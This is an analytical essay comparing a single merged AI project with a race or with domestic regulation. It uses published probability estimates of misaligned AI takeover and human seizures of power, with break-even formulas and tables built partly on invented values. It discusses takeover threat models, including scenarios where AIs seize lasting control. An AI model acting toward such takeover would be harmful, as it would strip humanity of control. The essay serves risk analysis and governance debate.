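All these comparisons depend on how good the future would be without either disaster. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, told his colleague Buck Shlegeris that even if humans stay in control and most of the resources of space go to countries about as democratic as France, the future might reach only 10 to 20% of its achievable value.

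On Greenblatt's scale, zero is a future run by an AI with some arbitrary goal he doesn't care about. The maximum is the future he would choose after thinking very hard and deferring to whichever body seemed most reasonable. He expects people to fall far short of this maximum, mostly because they won't think carefully about how to use such vast resources, and partly because they will still disagree after thinking. Since the maximum is his own considered ideal, part of the shortfall is other people getting what they want. Shlegeris is similarly pessimistic. He once assumed the future would be very good if AI didn't kill everyone, but now expects many countries to get their way and doesn't much like what they want.

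This makes either disaster less costly in absolute terms. If the democratic future is worth 15 out of 100, an AI that destroys all its value destroys 15 points, not 100. A dictator who would achieve 7.5 also costs much less than before. The two losses don't shrink by the same proportion, however, so r changes:

r = (democratic future − dictator's future) / (democratic future − AI's future)

The table uses invented values for the dictator and sets the AI's future at zero.

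| Value of the dictator's future | r if democracy would achieve 100 | r if democracy would achieve 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (half as good as Greenblatt's democracy) | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 0 (nothing of value) | 1 | 1 |
| −7.5 (cruel enough to be worse than nothing) | 1.08 | 1.5 |

If democracy would achieve nearly everything, the dictator's character hardly matters, because almost any dictator would lose nearly all of it. If democracy would achieve only 15, the same differences between dictators move r from 0.5 to 1.5, which is enough to decide whether the coalition is worthwhile. The value of the AI's future also matters more when democracy would achieve less. If the AI's future were worth 5 and the dictator's were worth nothing, r would be 1.5 using Greenblatt's value for democracy, but only 1.05 using the value of an ideal democracy.

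Greenblatt agrees that the future could have negative value. He estimates that about 0.5% of all the resources that anyone ever uses, in this universe and others, goes to deliberately optimised suffering. He doesn't divide this estimate between human rulers and AIs, so it doesn't show which would be worse.

His estimate also means that the quality of government matters when neither disaster happens. He compares a world that has a 5% chance of AI takeover and achieves 10% of the possible value if it avoids one with a world that has an 80% chance of takeover but achieves 50% if it avoids one. The second has a slightly higher expected value, at 10% against 9.5%, although he thinks choosing it would be a terrible trade in practice.

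Much smaller differences in how the coalition governs could decide whether it is worth forming. It has a 75% chance of avoiding both disasters. If its rules or habits reduced the value of those futures from 15 to 14, the expected loss would be 0.75, or 5% of the loss from an AI takeover. That would cancel the whole benefit of reducing takeover risk from 20% to 15%. Raising the value from 15 to 16 would double the benefit. The coalition's founders should therefore take as much care over who decides how to use AI afterwards as over who can stop a dangerous training run.

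## Where published estimates fall

Published estimates of AI takeover risk range from 7% to 90%, so almost any break-even point has some estimates above it and some below. Several of the highest estimates come from people who oppose a single project, and its best-known supporters made their case without giving a number, so the estimates don't show that supporters think takeover is more likely than critics do.

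### Below 10%, and 35%

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10% and conclude that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. In his podcast with Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at 35%, and the chance of any catastrophe that destroys much of the future's value, takeover included, at about 50%. He gave these figures as a general forecast, not as an argument for a single project.

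If a single project removed 30% of takeover risk, it would lower a 10% risk by 3 percentage points and a 35% risk by 10.5. If a seizure of power is as bad as a takeover (r = 1), the project is worthwhile under both estimates when it adds less than 3 points of seizure risk, and under neither when it adds more than 10.5. Between those values, it is worthwhile only under the 35% estimate.

| Share of takeover risk removed (f, illustrative) | Points saved at 10% | Points saved at 35% | Added seizure risk for which the answers differ |
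|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.5 | 1 to 3.5 points |
| 30% | 3 | 10.5 | 3 to 10.5 points |
| 60% | 6 | 21 | 6 to 21 points |

If a merger adds 5 points of seizure risk, a person who puts takeover risk at 10% and a person who puts it at 35% will disagree about whether to merge for any f between about 14% and 50%, even if they agree on everything else.

Hadshar and Davidson don't seem to be in that position, however, because they also expect f to be small. If they put f at 10%, accepting Greenblatt's 35% estimate of takeover risk would raise the benefit of a merger from 1 point to only 3.5, so they could still oppose any merger that added 4 points of seizure risk.

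Davidson's view that a human seizure of power might be worse than an AI takeover makes the test a little harder to pass. With r = 1.5 and f = 30%, the answers differ when the project adds between 2 and 7 points. Accounting for the fact that a takeover rules out a seizure makes the test easier to pass when takeover risk is high. If the chance of a seizure without the project is 10% in futures that avoid a takeover, the project could add up to 2.9 points to that chance and still pass at a takeover risk of 10%, and up to 12.5 points at 35%.

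Greenblatt's two figures can't supply the missing estimate of *a*, because the difference between them is the total risk of several kinds of disaster, not the change that a merger would cause in one of them. Subtracting 35% from 50% leaves 15 percentage points for other catastrophes, including seizures of power. Even that total is uncertain. He left some cases out of the 50%, such as takeovers by an AI that turns out to be fairly reasonable, and rulers who behave acceptably or later lose power. He didn't say whether the 35% also leaves out those AI takeovers. If it includes them and they account for 5 points, the other catastrophes add up to 20 points.

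He also called his 35% unconditional, so it averages over everything governments might do, including a merger. The formula uses the risk if there is no single project, but the correction is probably small. For example, if he thought there was a 20% chance of a single project and a 25% takeover risk with one (both numbers are invented), the risk without one would be 37.5%.

### Extinction, doom and takeover

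Estimates also differ because people are forecasting different events. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton. He said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said he thought the existential threat was above 50%. A project that removes 30% of takeover risk and adds 5 percentage points of seizure risk breaks even when takeover risk is 16.7%, which is above Hinton's 10% estimate and far below his other one.

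The first estimate covers only extinction within a set period, while the second has no stated time limit. An AI could also take lasting control and leave people alive, so someone's estimate of extinction risk is usually a minimum for their estimate of takeover risk. This also applies to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI killing everyone within a decade, which would be consistent with a takeover estimate of either 12% or 60%.

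Bensinger and his co-authors work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. They call human extinction the "expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. They don't give a percentage, but the phrase presumably means more than half. Suppose they put takeover risk at 90%, and that a single project would raise the chance of a seizure from 10% to 15% in futures without a takeover. Removing 1% of takeover risk would then be more than enough to make the project better than a race.

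Yet Nate Soares, one of the co-authors, wants a halt. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone could accept that one reckless project is slightly better than five and still think the important comparison is with having no project at all.

Daniel Kokotajlo is similar. He thinks a race would very probably end in an AI takeover, but he opposes a monopoly too.

On the other side, Aschenbrenner, in his chapter on a national project, and MacAskill, in his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", don't estimate how likely a takeover would be without the project. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on safety but doesn't estimate the risk under any of them. Readers therefore can't check whether these supporters' estimates are above the threshold and their critics' are below it. Aschenbrenner clearly thinks the danger is serious, but that doesn't reveal his estimate,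 because people who put the risk at 8% also think it is serious.

Dario Amodei's position is also hard to place. Eli Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2040*, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", apparently through a slowdown within the United States. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Good domestic rules would leave a single project very little takeover risk to remove if Amodei is right, and a great deal if Lifland is right, though in that case an American project would face the same shortage of time.

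### One forecaster, several levels of risk

Greenblatt's estimates vary more with government policy than they differ from Forethought's. Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans that depend on how much political will exists to reduce the danger. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows a slow, controlled transition with ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can, and in Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He puts takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

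A single project that removed 30% of the risk would lower it by 2.1 percentage points compared with Plan A and by 22.5 points compared with Plan E. If the project also added 5 points of seizure risk, the same forecaster would reject it as an alternative to Plan A but accept it as an alternative to Plan E.

These are estimates of what political will can achieve, not what a merger can. Several companies could work under Plan A's international agreement, and a single project could make as little effort as the developers in Plan E. The drop from 75% to 7% removes 91% of the risk, but that reduction could be attributed to a merger only if the merger also brought about the ten years and the cooperation.

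The fairest comparison holds political will constant and changes only the number of projects, and Greenblatt's plans don't do that.

*AI 2040* reuses most of these letters for a somewhat different list. In its Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up at least a month of its lead. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, collects the authors' estimates from the scenario and its supplements, including these figures for takeover risk.

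| Author | If companies race (Plan D) | If the leader spends some of its lead on safety (Plan C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | about 70% | 20 points |
| Lifland | 75% | about 50% | 25 points |
| Greenblatt | 45% | about 20% | 25 points |

The columns may not be exactly comparable, because the authors gave these estimates in different places and under slightly different assumptions. In his comparison of the plans, Lifland gives 60% for Plan C, not 50%, which would make his difference 15 points. Among the other authors, Thomas Larsen puts the risk under Plan C at roughly 70%, Romeo Dean at about half and Brendan Halstead at about a third.

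Kokotajlo thinks takeover is twice as likely as Greenblatt does if companies race, but they roughly agree on how many percentage points a moderate slowdown would save (last column). Greenblatt thinks caution removes more than half of his lower risk, while Kokotajlo thinks it removes less than a quarter of his higher one. The break-even test depends on f multiplied by t, so these two differences nearly cancel out.

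This makes sense if they disagree about how hard alignment is, since harder alignment makes takeover more likely but extra months less useful. If the same pattern holds for mergers, someone's estimate of takeover risk is a much weaker guide to whether they should support a single project than it first appears from the formula. Combining Kokotajlo's 90% with Greenblatt's view of how much caution helps would be a mistake, since neither of them believes both.

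On Greenblatt's figures, the case for a merger weakens quickly as the alternative improves. If the risk without a merger is 45%, a project that removes 30% of it lowers the risk by 13.5 percentage points. At 20%, the same project lowers it by 6 points, only 1 more than an added seizure risk of 5 points. The fraction removed, f, would probably also be lower at 20%, because the leading company would already have slowed down somewhat, which is part of what supporters want from a merger.

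### Lifland's comparison of the plans

Lifland's "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*, comes closest to estimating what a single project would change. For each plan, he estimates the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and the chance of a great future if governments or companies attempt the plan from early 2029. The figures below follow Hamamoto, who updated them from the version online on 4 October 2026. The takeover column is 100% minus Lifland's chance of avoiding a takeover.

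| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | No takeover, but not great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | about 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| C: leader spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 20% |
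| D: race | about 1 year | 75% | 10% | 15% |

The last column assumes that no future with a misaligned takeover counts as great.

In the scenario, Plan B includes a single national project. The president announces a US-led coalition and threatens to treat countries outside it as adversaries. The staff, chips and algorithms of the major American laboratories go into one project, which the president ultimately controls. Other countries ask how they can check what the project is doing, but the United States won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Cyberattacks between the United States and China grow into physical sabotage. By 2031 the president's advisers are pushing for one of two bad options: handing control to the AIs or escalating towards war.

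If Plan B stands for a single project, Lifland's figures give a value of f for each alternative.

| Plan B instead of | Share of takeover risk removed (f) | Change in the chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|
| D: race | 33% | +15 points |
| C: leader spends some of its lead | 17% | +5 points |
| C+: domestic regulation | 9% | none |
| A: verified slowdown | −79% | −17 points |

Compared with a race, Plan B cuts takeover risk by a third, or 25 percentage points, and more than doubles the chance of a great future. But domestic regulation achieves 20 of those 25 points without sabotaging anyone. Plan B's further 5-point cut doesn't make a great future any more likely than it is under domestic regulation, because futures that avoid a takeover but aren't great become 5 points more likely.

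If this last increase consisted entirely of seizures of power, and these were as bad as takeovers, the added seizure risk compared with domestic regulation would be 5 points and f would be 9%. Plan B would then break even at a takeover risk of 55%, which is Lifland's figure for domestic regulation, so the two plans would tie.

The probability of avoiding a takeover but falling short of a great future rises from 15% under a race to 25% under Plan B, because Plan B makes avoiding a takeover twice as likely. Among futures without a takeover, the share that falls short of great is 60% under a race, 50% under Plan B and 44% under domestic regulation. Lifland apparently thinks that if humans keep control, they are more likely to use it well after Plan B than after a race.

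*AI 2040* predicts that in a race, even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group or perhaps one person will control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that some of the options the AIs offer will amount to taking over the world. If this is right, competition between companies does little to prevent a seizure of power, and merging the companies adds less danger than critics think. The paper doesn't estimate the added danger, but its view resembles the case where one company pulls far ahead, in which the added seizure risk was close to zero.

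### Why Plan B is a poor test of a merger

Lifland's estimates for Plan B don't separate the effect of merging the laboratories from the effect of sabotaging China. The plan is meant to slow China down as well as speed up safety work, and the extra time could come from either. His list has no plan that merges the laboratories without sabotage, or that uses sabotage while American companies go on competing. If sabotage accounts for most of the 5-point improvement over domestic regulation, a merger by itself might remove only 2% or 3% of takeover risk. But sabotage could also make the plan's good outcomes less likely, since it raises the risk of war no matter who controls the project.

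Lifland's estimate may not include the merger. In Hamamoto's summary, the supplement defines Plan B by the sabotage and by spending the resulting lead on safety, and the merged project appears only in the story about Plan B. Lifland also made separate estimates for two versions, one that includes physical attacks and one limited to cyberattacks and interference with supply chains. One version leaves about two years for safety and the other about three, but takeover risk under either depends on what the government does with that time.

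A future can also fall short of great without anyone seizing power. Governments could waste most of the resources of space, treat AI systems cruelly, or fight a destructive war. Greenblatt thinks ordinary democracies might achieve only 10 to 20% of the possible value. In the same podcast, Shlegeris says that harmful concentration of power and terrible choices by humans who keep control may each matter about as much as AI takeover to how well the future goes. If only 2 of the 5 extra points in Plan B came from seizures of power, *a* would be 2 points, and the break-even takeover risk compared with domestic regulation would be 22%, well below Lifland's 55%.

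Small errors in the estimates can also change f substantially. Every figure for Plans B to D is a multiple of five, so Lifland probably rounded them. f would be 16% if takeover risk were 48% under Plan B and 57% under domestic regulation, but 2% if the risks were 52% and 53%. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The tie between Plan B and domestic regulation shows only that he sees no clear difference between them, not that they are equally good.

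The table is more useful as a rough limit on f. In a race, Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of safety work during the critical period. Under Plan A, he expects a million, along with about 200,000 times as much computing power for safety and five extra years. He estimates that together these remove 63% of takeover risk. A merged American project might gain several months or perhaps a year, so it would be odd to accept Lifland's general picture and still expect the project to remove half of the risk. Someone who prefers Greenblatt's 2025 figures, in which the risk is 91% lower under the best plan than under the worst, could be more optimistic.

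The two sets of estimates shouldn't be mixed, though. Greenblatt's 7% was for his own Plan A, while the individual authors' takeover estimates for the *AI 2040* version range from 19% to 30%. The later plan allows for imperfect execution, which may account for some of the difference, and some of its authors are more pessimistic than Greenblatt.

### Which alternative is likely?

If Plan B beats a race and only ties with regulation, whether to choose it depends on whether a race or regulation would happen otherwise. Five of the authors estimated the chance of each plan. All five thought the race was most likely, at 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Larsen). Their estimates were 10–20% for Plan C, 8–25% for domestic regulation and 3–15% for Plan A, slightly lower than the 5–20% they give for something like Plan A.

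Leaving out Plan B and weighting by the midpoint of each range gives a rough forecast of the alternative. With Lifland's figures for the outcomes, average takeover risk would be about 62% and the average chance of a great future about 19%. Compared with this forecast, Plan B would reduce takeover risk by about a fifth and raise the chance of a great future by 6 percentage points. This supports the argument for comparing a single project with what will probably happen rather than with the best policy anyone can imagine.

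But the authors put the chance of Plan B itself at only 8–15%, no higher than the chance of domestic regulation. Someone with enough influence to bring about Plan B could apparently bring about regulation instead, with about the same chance of a great future, less risk of war and no monopoly. The mixture of alternatives is a good comparison for someone who can only support Plan B or do nothing, but Congress and the president have more options.

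The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. They think that even if it were executed well, it would be significantly worse than a verified slowdown or a halt, and that officials could easily turn it into sabotage with no slowdown. That would leave the dangers of a race in place and concentrate power further. In Lifland's post of 1 December 2026, Plan B is a last resort. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. He would continue only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

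Lifland estimates that a verified slowdown is far better than Plan B, and that Plan B is far better than a race, so he favors trying for the slowdown first as long as failure doesn't make Plan B much harder. A supporter of a single project could accept all of his estimates and disagree only about whether China would ever sign a slowdown agreement.

### Two views from one institute

Comparing MacAskill with Hadshar and Davidson, whose paper argues against a Western merger, is useful because they worked on these questions at the same institute and share many assumptions. Hadshar and Davidson think takeover risk is below 10%. MacAskill gives no figure in his plan, but he has become more hopeful that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, so his reason for favouring a coalition is probably not that he thinks takeover is much more likely than they do.

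Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different pairs of options. Forethought's paper compares one Western project with several. In his strongest argument, MacAskill compares a coalition with a project run by the US government alone. Hadshar, Davidson and MacAskill could all accept the invented figures in the following example. Suppose takeover risk is 10% and a coalition would remove 30% of it, whether it replaced a US-only project or well-regulated companies. If it replaced a US-only project and lowered seizure risk by 2 points, it would be worthwhile at any level of takeover risk. If it replaced well-regulated companies and raised seizure risk by 4 points, it would break even at a takeover risk of 13.3%, so at 10% it would do more harm than good.

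MacAskill agrees with them that a coalition would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would, but he still tentatively prefers it. He is more confident than they are that a merged project would gain a lead and use it to pause (a difference over *f*), and he has more faith in written limits (a difference over *a*). They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and say no plan they have seen comes close to answering this. MacAskill tries to answer it with split keys and foreign data centres.

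The two camps may also disagree about what will happen if nobody plans a project. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could keep several companies going, while *AGI and World Government*, from the same series as MacAskill's plan, expects a rushed national project. Someone who changed their mind about this could switch camps without changing their estimate of takeover risk.

The relative loss, r, seems to matter less to the difference between Davidson and MacAskill. Davidson leans towards an r above 1 and MacAskill doesn't give a figure, but raising r from 1 to 1.5 in the second example moves the break-even point only from 13.3% to 20%. Changing the alternative from regulated companies to a US-only project removes the break-even point.

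Their positions would be much easier to compare if all three estimated the chances of a takeover and of a seizure under regulated private development, a US-only project and a coalition. With those six estimates from each, readers could tell whether the three disagree about the projects or only about which alternative to expect.
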